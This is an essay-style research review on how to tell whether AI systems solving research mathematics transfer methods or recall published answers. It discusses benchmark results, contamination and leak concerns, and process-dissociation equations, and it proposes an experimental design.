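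Three of the four systems translated the argument. In the terms used for the fortress story, they found a source without a hint, mapped it onto the target and adapted it. The fourth, Momus, used Schwartz's theorem as though it already covered the new case, so it found the source but failed to adapt it. The test computers could download papers, so the source may have come from the internet rather than the models' weights.

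The evidence that the systems used Schwartz's paper is unusually clear. ProofCouncil's solution used the paper's special terms and its labels B, T, D and H, but never cited it. A solver who found the same argument independently would be unlikely to choose the same letters. Although the mathematics was correct, the referees said that such a submission from a person would probably be rejected immediately.

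Another problem was to find the probabilities p for which a weighted average of independent variables, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, is at least p with probability at least p. The contributors' main idea was to connect this with a conjecture almost 40 years old about sums of numbers. ProofCouncil derived a criterion that amounts to a case of that conjecture but did not make the connection, so it missed a published result that would have settled the question for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. The referees still passed its partial answer, which included a family of values that appeared to be new.

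ProofCouncil's most impressive solution concerned the long-run behaviour of a heat equation with random disturbances. The three contributors took four to five weeks to prove the result. ProofCouncil applied a published lemma differently than they did, proved a stronger intermediate result, and finished with a standard argument. All three referees judged the proof essentially flawless and new. The solution is probably a combination of methods on the earlier scale of reuse. It is good evidence of transfer because the only known proof was unpublished and used a different approach.

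Missing citations make it hard to tell how far a model has moved an idea from its original context, and the citations that do appear can mislead. On a geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited an earlier paper for a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove, but the paper contains no such theorem. A reader who trusted the citation would have wrongly classified the answer as retrieval. Attribution has improved since then, but in the third batch the referees found adequate citations in only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions and 7 of ProofCouncil's.

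First Proof publishes the solutions after each batch, so later tests on the same problems provide weaker evidence. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its harness passed all ten problems of the second batch. One was a partial result, and an AI verifier, not expert referees, accepted the other nine. Anyone who repeats such a test also has to show that the system could not reach the published solutions and that its model's training ended before they appeared.

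### Closed-book tests and the live web

*OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) is a larger benchmark that measures how much access to published solutions matters. It contains 110 problems that were open at the start of 2026 and that people or AI systems solved later in the year. Yao, Wang and Zhang tested seven AI agents on 40 of these problems and required a proof in Lean. Each agent had three hours per problem and worked under three conditions: closed-book, with search limited to material from before 6 January 2026, and with access to the live web.

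| Model | Closed-book | Search limited to before 6 January | Live web |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 7 | 5 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 3 | 24 |
| GPT-6-luna | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3 | 2 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The limited search didn't help overall, so access to older mathematics can't explain the success with the live web. In the full set of live-web runs, which includes a second series where agents could stop early, 167 of the 181 solutions came after the agent had fetched a page with a known solution. Agents solved one Erdős problem in 11 of 14 attempts with the live web and in none of 28 attempts without it. Each solution came after the agent had opened the problem's page or its discussion thread, which linked to a proof. These agents had looked the solution up and, at most, adapted it, rather than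 transferring a method from another problem or recalling an answer from their weights.

A model can pass a closed-book test by recalling a solution from its training data, so Yao and colleagues also report scores that exclude problems whose solutions appeared before the model's training cutoff. These scores also leave out problems that an earlier model from the same developer had solved, because the developer could have trained on the solution before anyone published it. These exclusions leave 15 of the 40 problems for GPT-6.1-sol, which solved four of them closed-book. With so few problems, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 8 to 55 per cent.

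Most closed-book successes were also on a few easier problems. Across runs without the live web, agents produced 53 solutions to only eight problems, and 44 of the solutions were to three problems that people had solved with short constructions.

### Why AI discoveries and low scores can both be real

According to the published solutions, an AI system produced the key mathematics for 55 of the 110 problems in *OpenFrontiers*. Similar systems solved few of the problems when tested. These results are compatible because the benchmark counts failed attempts, which a list of published solutions leaves out.

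According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and in October 2026 released results on 372 of them, or 9.3 per cent. About 63 per cent of these results were full solutions, and many of the others solved special cases. At 9.3 per cent, a model would solve 3.7 of 40 problems on average, well within the range of 0 to 7 that Yao and colleagues found closed-book. The comparison is rough because the models and problems differ. The benchmark contains only problems that somebody has solved, which should raise the rate, but it also requires a Lean proof, which should lower it, since only 42 per cent of OpenAI's results came with a complete one.

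Results also depend on how long the agents work. When Yao and colleagues let agents decide when to stop, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the GPT models usually stopped within minutes and solved at most two problems closed-book. When the researchers kept resuming the session until time ran out, Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved four problems instead of none, and GPT-6.1-sol solved seven instead of two. The extra time gave the agents no new sources, so their earlier failures were weak evidence about what they could do.

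Repeated attempts have a similar effect. A model that solves a problem 5 per cent of the time has a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Balakin, Bóna and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 100 research-level questions written by 49 mathematicians. After one attempt by each of five models, 41 questions remained unsolved. Twenty attempts by each of three models reduced this to 16, and three attempts by each of two more powerful models reduced it to two. Some of these successes could be lucky guesses, because the questions have definite answers and a single correct attempt counted as a solution.

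*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) states the general claim about AI and mathematics as a template: some AI tools will, at some cost and with some human supervision, accomplish some research tasks at some success rate. A report of a discovery that omits the number of problems tried, the cost and the human guidance leaves most of the template blank. Human guidance also matters for judging transfer, because a person who suggests the right method has already found the source for the model.

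### A random sample of conjectures

Famous problems and problems experts select for tests may not be typical of mathematics. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) instead drew 200 recent mathematics papers at random and took one conjecture from each. They made up to three attempts per conjecture, each with a different model. Only the first model could search the web, but later models received the notes from earlier attempts.

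| Attempt | Model | Counterexamples | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-5.6 Sol | 49 | 33 |
| Second | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 15 | 11 |
| Third | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 6 | 11 |
| Total | | 70 | 55 |

The models proposed resolutions for 125 of the 200 conjectures, at a median cost of less than $2 per attempt. A fresh copy of the model that had written each solution reviewed it, and 84 per cent passed, but no experts checked the results.

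The same kind of review rated the counterexamples' novelty on a four-step scale. "Off-the-shelf" examples are those any specialist would try, "standard constructions" modify them in routine ways, "nontrivial modifications" require a less obvious choice, and "genuinely novel" examples can't be reduced to known ingredients. About 60 per cent of the accepted counterexamples from the first two attempts were off-the-shelf, and the rest were standard constructions. In the third attempt, five of the six were nontrivial modifications.

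If these ratings are right, most of the counterexamples came from near transfer, in which the solver needed only to try a familiar object on a new conjecture. This would help explain why counterexamples made up 56 per cent of the resolutions here but only 21 per cent of the results that OpenAI released in October. Mathematicians have probably already tried the standard objects on well-known problems, but a conjecture from a recent paper may have had little testing.

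Some counterexamples refuted only the literal wording of a conjecture. They used cases, such as a graph with a single point, that the conjecture's authors had probably excluded without saying so. The reviewing models often flagged this. Such an answer can be correct as written and still be weak evidence of whether the model could solve the intended problem.

The novelty ratings depend heavily on the judge. A model that reviews a copy of its own work may share its mistakes and gaps in knowledge, so it could mistake an unfamiliar construction for a new one. When new ideas are rare, even a fairly good judge can be wrong about most of the solutions it labels new. Suppose 5 per cent of solutions contain a new idea, and the judge recognises 80 per cent of these but also wrongly accepts 10 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 solutions, it will label 135 as new, but only 40 of them, about 30 per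 cent, will contain a new idea. A better audit would have experts rate a random sample without knowing the model's verdict. It would also include solutions of known origin, to measure how often the judge is wrong.

Although the conjectures were recent, the researchers found that nine of the proofs were for conjectures already settled by a revised version of the source paper or by a later paper. In three of those cases, the model's answer also contained an independent argument. An audit therefore has to examine the model's argument as well as check for a published solution.

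### When unpublished work may have travelled

An unpublished idea can still reach a model or the people who run it. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports a dispute over the credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

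A literature search can't settle this dispute, because neither side claims that the method had been published. If somebody suggested the method to the agents, they started with a source and a hint, much like the students who received the fortress story and were told to use it. If the agents found the method themselves, they also had to recall a useful source or invent the method. The proof is the same in both cases, so an outside investigator would need the agents' original prompts, dated logs, and records of which user data had entered training to tell them apart.

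First Proof's organisers tried to prevent such doubts before their tests. For the first batch, they opted out of having their conversations used for training, but Google still kept the data for three days and OpenAI for 30, so they used a service that retained no data for the second batch.

### Models that stop at an earlier date

Another way to rule out recent leaks is to train a model from scratch only on text from before a certain date. Researchers have trained models like this, including one whose text ends in 1913. Its training data can't include Einstein's general theory of relativity, which dates from 1915. An experimenter could give the model the evidence available in 1913, including the small unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit, and compare the theories it generates with later physics. The experimenter wouldn't need to find an unpublished problem.

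Later text is hard to keep out of the training data. A scanned book from 1890 may have a modern introduction, a library may have recorded the wrong date, and examples that a modern model wrote for fine-tuning can contain later ideas. Experimenters can test for leaks by pairing true statements about later events with equally plausible false ones and checking whether the model gives the true ones a higher probability. With 200 independent pairs, a model with no knowledge of the later events should choose correctly about half the time, with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. A score of 60 per cent would suggest a leak, unless a well-informed reader in 1913 could have predicted some of the events. Running the same test on events from before 1913 would show whether the model can do the task at all.

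Passing such a test doesn't prove that the training text excludes a particular theory, because the text could contain one misdated physics paper and nothing about later wars. The experimenter also has to search the text for the theory's main terms and equations. A failure to discover the theory would be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1914 than modern models train on, so the model may be too weak.

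Telling a modern model to ignore everything after 1913 would be much cheaper, but it wouldn't remove anything from the model's weights. As in the counterfactual tasks, what the model already knows can still affect its answers. Even if it never mentioned Einstein, it could choose Mercury's orbit from dozens of unexplained observations because it has learned which one turned out to matter. The choice would look like insight, even though the most important hint came from knowledge after 1913.

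## A combined test with a worked calculation

Each design described so far rules out some explanations of a correct answer and leaves others open.

| Design | What researchers vary | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source experiment | Whether the solver receives a relevant source | Prior ability as the cause of a gain | Help from the format or length of the source, without a matched control |
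| Counterfactual task | The rules | Recall of the usual answer | Lack of practice, longer computation, direct practice with the unusual rules |
| New numbers | The values in a known problem | Recall of the old answer | A practised template, harder arithmetic |
| Condition that requires another method | The method that works | Reuse of the old method | A harder method |
| Training-data search | Nothing | Copies that the search would have found | Missed copies, and whether the model used the copies it saw |
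| Controlled training | What the model has learned | Unknown earlier exposure | Whether the result holds for larger models and broader data |
| Intervention inside a model | Activations or weights | A stored answer as the model's only route | Where the model learned the steps |
| Unpublished research problem | Whether a solution was in print | Recall of a published solution | Near copies, close precedents, leaks |

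Perturbations and counterfactual tasks measure how much a solver depends on the familiar form of a problem, but they don't identify what it learned from. Suppose a model correctly adds the numbers from 1 to 250. It can't have done so by recalling 5,050, the answer to the textbook problem, but it may have learned the pairing trick from the textbook, memorized a formula elsewhere or practised on hundreds of similar sums. A source experiment can show that one particular example helps, because the researcher decides which runs include it. It doesn't show whether the model recited 5,050 when it solved the original problem, so a combined test needs both a taught source and changed problems.

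### Process dissociation

Psychologists can estimate how much two processes contribute to the same answers using process dissociation, a method Larry Jacoby introduced in 1991. According to Balota (2026), in *Attention, memory and consciousness*, Jacoby started from the idea that no memory test measures only one process. A person may recognise a word because they remember reading it or because it merely feels familiar. Jacoby therefore compared a condition in which both processes lead to the same response with one in which they lead to opposite responses.

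*Automatic and Controlled Components of Judgment and Decision Making* (Ferreira, Garcia-Marques and colleagues, 2006) illustrates the method with a test of fame. People read a list of names and later judge whether each name belongs to a famous person. The experimenter says either that everyone on the list was famous (the inclusion condition) or that nobody on it was (the exclusion condition). People who remember seeing a name on the list will call it famous only in the inclusion condition. People who don't remember the list but find the name familiar may call it famous in both.

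Ferreira and colleagues applied the same logic to reasoning problems. In one problem, a group contains 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and a randomly chosen member, Dan, enjoys carpentry and mathematical puzzles. The description suggests an engineer, but the proportions make a lawyer more likely. If the group instead contains 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, both suggest an engineer. The researchers gave students 10 problems of this general kind, asking some to rely on intuition and others to reason like scientists. The estimated contribution of rules was 0.10 for students told to use intuition and 0.33 for those told to reason like scientists, while the contribution of intuition hardly changed (0.70 and 0.76).

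The method can be adapted to language models by treating transfer and answer recall as the two processes. Let T be the probability that transfer produces the right answer, and R the probability that the model recalls the stored answer to the original problem. On original items, either process gives the right answer. On changed items, the stored answer is wrong, so a model outputs it only if it recalls that answer and transfer fails. If the processes are independent,

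I = T + R(1 − T)

E = R(1 − T)

where I is the share of original items answered correctly and E is the share of changed items given the *old* answer. Other wrong answers don't count towards E. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives T = I − E, and the second then gives R = E/(1 − T).

Suppose I is 0.90 and E is 0.15. Then T = 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75, and R = 0.15/0.25 = 0.60.

| What the model can do | Share of items | Response to the original | Response to the changed version |
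|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer and recall | 45% | Correct | Correct |
| Transfer only | 30% | Correct | Correct |
| Recall only | 15% | Correct | Old answer |
| Neither | 10% | Wrong | Another wrong answer |

The model has a stored answer for 60 per cent of the items but needs it for only 15 per cent. A researcher who looked only at the old answers would miss most of the recall.

T is broader than its name suggests because it includes any process that works on both versions, such as filling in a practised template. The equations can separate answer recall from these other processes, but only a source experiment can show that a particular source helped.

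The equations also assume that transfer determines the response when both processes are available. If recall always determines it instead, E equals R, and the same data give R = 0.15 and T = 0.75/0.85, or about 0.88. The estimate of recall differs fourfold between these assumptions, so an experiment has to test which one holds.

### Trying the equations on real data

The Stroop task has both required conditions. People name the colour a word appears in, and the word may name the same colour or a different one. *CogBattery* (2026), which compares language models with people on psychological tests, reports how often each group answered with the word instead of the colour. Here T stands for naming the colour and R for the habit of reading the word.

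| | Correct when word and colour match (I) | Word given when they differ (E) | T | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 92.6% | 37.6% | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| People | 97.6% | 4.2% | 0.93 | 0.64 |

The equations predict that models will be correct on 55.0 per cent of the conflicting trials and people on 93.4 per cent. The observed figures were 55.5 and 92.5 per cent, so the equations fit well. On these estimates, models and people differ more in how reliably they name the colour than in how strong their reading habit is.

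The estimate of R for people is fragile. It is 0.042 divided by 0.066, so a change of one percentage point in I would move it to 0.55 or 0.75. If E is zero, R is also zero, however many answers the solver has stored. For this reason, Ferreira and colleagues left out students who never gave the intuitive answer when it conflicted with the rule. The same difficulty arises with a strong language model that always solves the changed problem, because its answers contain no information about recall.

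One remedy is to make transfer harder. In another experiment by Ferreira and colleagues, students had to keep a number in mind while they answered. A seven-digit number lowered the estimate for rules more than a one-digit number did, and left the estimate for intuition largely unchanged. Limiting a language model's written reasoning might have a similar effect. If it lowers T without changing R, old answers will become more frequent and recall will be easier to measure.

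### When the changed items are harder

The equations require T and R to be the same for both versions of a problem, an assumption known as invariance. Suppose the changed items are harder, so that T is 0.75 on the originals but only 0.60 on the changed items, while R remains 0.60. The model then gives the old answer to 0.60 × 0.40 = 24 per cent of the changed items. The equations yield T = 0.66 and R = 0.71, so part of the extra difficulty is wrongly counted as recall.

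Changing an item can also make the model less likely to retrieve the stored answer. If R falls from 0.60 to 0.30 on the changed items and T stays at 0.75, E is 0.075. The estimates are then T = 0.83 and R = 0.43, which overstates the model's ability to transfer.

The remaining errors help check whether both processes are equally strong on both versions. If they are, wrong answers other than the old one should be as common on changed items as all wrong answers are on the originals. In the first hypothetical calculation, both rates are 10 per cent. The rate on changed items rises to 16 per cent if those items are harder, and to 17.5 per cent if recall is weaker. Equal rates don't prove that T and R are the same on both versions, because a fall in T and a rise in R can cancel out.

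In *Invariance violations and the CNI model of moral judgments*, Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer tested a similar assumption in research on moral dilemmas. The usual choice between acting and not acting produces too few kinds of response to reveal a violation, so they added an option to skip the dilemma. This let them estimate the strength of each process separately in each condition, and they found that the strengths differed. They also cite earlier violations in the Stroop task and in memory tests. For a language model, an option to answer "I can't determine this" could serve the same purpose.

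The best protection is to match the difficulty of the items beforehand, but the version that is harder for people can be easier for models. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) altered 30 well-known riddles to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, three days after he arrived. Nine language models solved 84.9 per cent of the originals and 50.7 per cent of the altered riddles, while 100 people solved 50.5 and 80.5 per cent.

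People found the altered riddles easier, so greater difficulty is a poor explanation for the models' drop. About 91 per cent of the models' errors on these riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. This is a habitual approach that may or may not involve recalling the original answer. None of the models used an extended reasoning mode, so the results may not apply to models that do.

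### Objections to independence

The equations also assume that a model is no more likely to recall an answer when transfer would succeed than when it would fail. Curran and Hintzman (1995), in *Violations of the Independence Assumption in Process Dissociation*, challenged this assumption for human memory, arguing that some items favour both processes, which makes the automatic process look weaker than it is.

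The same could easily happen with language models, because famous problems tend to have both widely published answers and well-practised methods. Suppose half the items are famous, with T = 0.95 and R = 0.90, and half are obscure, with T = 0.55 and R = 0.30. The averages are again 0.75 and 0.60. The model gives the old answer to 4.5 per cent of the changed famous items and 13.5 per cent of the changed obscure ones, which average to E = 0.09. The equations still give T = 0.75, but they estimate R as 0.09/0.25 = 0.36, far below the true average of 0.60.

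*In defense of functional independence* (Jacoby, Begg and Toth, 1997) countered that even very high correlations between items were likely to have trivial effects, and that Curran and Hintzman's results probably came from using the procedure under unsuitable conditions. Balota describes one such condition, in which people complete a word with whatever comes to mind and only then check whether they remember it. When Jacoby used instructions that discouraged this strategy, the results fitted the independence assumption.

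Jacoby and Shrout (1997), in *Toward a Psychometric Analysis of Violations of the Independence Assumption in Process Dissociation*, distinguished the averaging of different people and items, as in the example of famous and obscure problems, from a dependence between the processes on a single trial, which nobody can observe directly. Hintzman and Curran (1997), in *More Than One Way to Violate Independence*, replied that their own analysis had not confused the two and that both cause non-independence.

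Researchers have often defended the independence assumption by showing that the estimate of automatic memory stays constant when deliberate memory changes. *On the logic of testing the independence assumption in the process-dissociation procedure* (Hirshman, 1998) points out that this doesn't prove the assumption, since other causes can also keep the estimate constant. It recommends comparing how well models with and without independence fit the data. This comparison requires more data than the two numbers I and E, because a model with dependence has a third unknown.

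With language models, researchers can get the extra data by running the same item many times in fresh contexts. They can then estimate I and E for each item separately, which removes much of the averaging problem. They can also fine-tune a model on selected answers, so that they know which answers it has stored. Neither option is available with people, who remember the first attempt.

### A proposed experiment

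The following experiment is a proposal that combines these methods with those of the earlier studies. It is intended for an open-weight model with public training data. The researchers write a large number of problem families, each built around a different method. One family might contain:

- an original target, such as counting the entries in all subsets of ten objects (5,120)
- a changed target, which leaves out the empty set and the full set, so that the answer is 5,110 but pairing still works
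- a comprehension check, such as whether the set of all ten objects counts
- a control task with the same arithmetic but no need for the method, such as 511 × 10

Each family also has four possible sources, which cross surface and structural similarity as Holyoak and Koh did with their light-bulb stories.

| Source problem and method | Looks like the target | Method works on the target |
|---|---|---|
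| Entries in all subsets of six letters, by pairing | Yes | Yes |
| Sum of the numbers from 1 to 100, by pairing | No | Yes |
| Number of ways to choose two of ten objects, by counting choices | Yes | No |
| 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512, by doubling and subtracting | No | No |

This family only illustrates the layout, because any current model will know all these methods. Families in the real test need unpublished methods or newly invented rules. The researchers should search the training data for both targets and all the sources, by meaning as well as wording, and drop any family they find there.

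People then solve the original and changed targets without a source, and the researchers revise or drop pairs that differ in success rate or solution time. These people's answers may also include valid solutions that the researchers overlooked. Fascendini and colleagues planned to accept only the standard answer to each riddle, but found while scoring that some riddles had other logical solutions. They reported results with and without those solutions counted as correct, and the main finding held in both cases.

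The first part of the experiment puts the source in the prompt. Each target appears with no source or with one of the four sources, and each source appears with and without a hint that an earlier problem may help. Prompts with a source also contain distractors. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the number of distractors and their similarity to the target as separate factors, and the experiment should too. In the human studies the paper cites, irrelevant details reduced transfer, and related speech disrupted memory more than unrelated speech. Scorers should record answers copied from a distractor, because these indicate confusion between problems rather than recall from training.

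Every run needs a fresh context, because a model that has just seen a series of changed problems might become less likely to give stored answers. Balota describes a similar effect in a Stroop experiment, where the estimated influence of the word was 0.56 when most trials had matching words and colours, but 0.30 when most had conflicting ones.

In the second part, the researchers put the material in the model's weights by fine-tuning four copies: one on the worked sources, one on the answers to the original targets without any working, one on both, and one on unrelated problems of similar length and format. All four copies then attempt the original and changed targets without a source in the prompt.

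The copy trained on unrelated problems has stored none of the answers, so any difference between its scores on the two versions measures how much harder the changed version is for this model. The copy trained on both the sources and the answers can test whether transfer or recall takes priority when they lead to different answers. If this copy reliably recalls the original answers and could solve 75 per cent of the changed targets by transfer, it should give the original answer on about 25 per cent of the changed targets if transfer takes priority, and on nearly all of them if recall does.

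The table gives the predictions for three simple hypotheses, assuming that the model understands the problem and can do the arithmetic.

| Arm | The model transfers the taught method | The model recalls the target's answer | The model already had the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| No source, original target | Mostly wrong | Correct if it has stored the answer | Correct |
| No source, changed target | Mostly wrong, with varied errors | Old answer | Correct |
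| Source whose method doesn't work, changed target | Same as with no source | Old answer | Correct |
| Source whose method works, no hint, changed target | More often correct, especially if the source looks similar | Old answer | Correct, with no gain |
| Source whose method works, with a hint, changed target | Correct most often, even if the source looks different | Old answer | Correct, with no gain |
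| Copy fine-tuned on the sources | More often correct on both targets | No gain | No gain |
| Copy fine-tuned on the answers | No gain | Correct on the original, old answer on the changed target | No gain |

The comprehension check and the control task test the assumptions behind the table. A source may mislead the model, as Huang and colleagues found with worked solutions to nearly identical competition problems. If the model applies the wrong method because it was given a similar-looking source that uses it, surface similarity has affected its choice.

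Most models will probably show a mix of these patterns. We can then use the process-dissociation equations to estimate how much answer recall contributes, and the comparison between sources to estimate how much the method itself helps.

Using more families makes the estimates more precise. With 200 families, one run of each version and the hypothetical figures of 0.90 and 0.15, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 6 percentage points for T and 13 for R. With 50 families, it is about 13 points for T and 25 for R. These margins assume that results on different items are independent.

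Before testing the language model, the researchers should publish the scoring rules, the criteria for excluding items, and the main comparison. A sensible main comparison is how often the model solves changed targets when given a source with the right method versus one with the wrong method, where both sources look different from the target. The mixed model used to reanalyse GSM-Symbolic can then estimate the effects of source, hint and similarity.

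### A version for closed models

Outside researchers usually can't search a closed model's training data or control what it has learned. They can still run the first part of the experiment, with new families and the sources in the prompt. If money is short, four prompts per family are enough for the main comparisons: the original target, the changed target alone, the changed target with a useful source, and the changed target with a matched useless source.

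New problem families are good for testing transfer, but a model should have no stored answers to them, so studying recall also requires well-known problems with carefully matched changes. Fascendini and colleagues tested for stored text by giving each model the first 40 per cent of a riddle and asking for the rest. The models reproduced up to 43 per cent of the riddles almost word for word. When a model's output showed more memorization of a riddle, its odds of solving that riddle were 1.43 times as high, but its odds of solving the altered version were 0.76 times as high.

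This opposite effect is better evidence of recall than the drop in accuracy alone, because greater general ability should improve performance on both versions. Failing the completion test is weak evidence that a model has never seen a problem, because the model may have stored the answer without the exact wording of the question, or its developer may have trained it not to reproduce long passages.

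The closed version can't test whether a model finds a source in its weights. Testing that would require the developer to run the fine-tuning arms or let outside evaluators run them.

### A single solution that nobody can rerun

Sometimes the only evidence is one striking solution. The developer may have withdrawn the model, or the run may have cost too much to repeat. Once the solution is published, newer models may have trained on it. Researchers can't estimate T and R from one answer, but they can still compare how well different explanations account for the surviving evidence.

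Investigators should first preserve the prompts, logs, tool calls and model version, and record every suggestion a person made. Experts who haven't read the solution can then list the most likely sources and the traces each would leave, such as unusual notation, a particular order of steps or a characteristic mistake. Writing the list before reading the solution makes it harder to choose traces that fit it. A separate group can search for earlier solutions, including those that call the problem by another name.

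Suppose the search finds no earlier solution, and that it would have missed an existing one 30 per cent of the time. If transfer is taken to mean that no earlier solution exists, this result favours transfer over answer recall by 1/0.30, or about 3.3 to 1. Suppose the log also contains a failed approach that led to the final idea, and experts judge such a record three times as likely under transfer as under recall. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, together they favour transfer by 10 to 1. An observer who initially gave transfer a 20 per cent probability would raise it to about 71 per cent.

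These numbers are hypothetical, and the judgement about the log is the weakest of them, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. The researchers should repeat the calculation with figures less favourable to transfer. If the log is no more likely under transfer than under recall, the same observer ends with a probability of about 45 per cent for transfer.

If the original model version is still available, researchers can also test it closed-book on new variants of the problem, including some where the published method fails. Success would show that the model can adapt the method, though it may have produced the original solution in another way.
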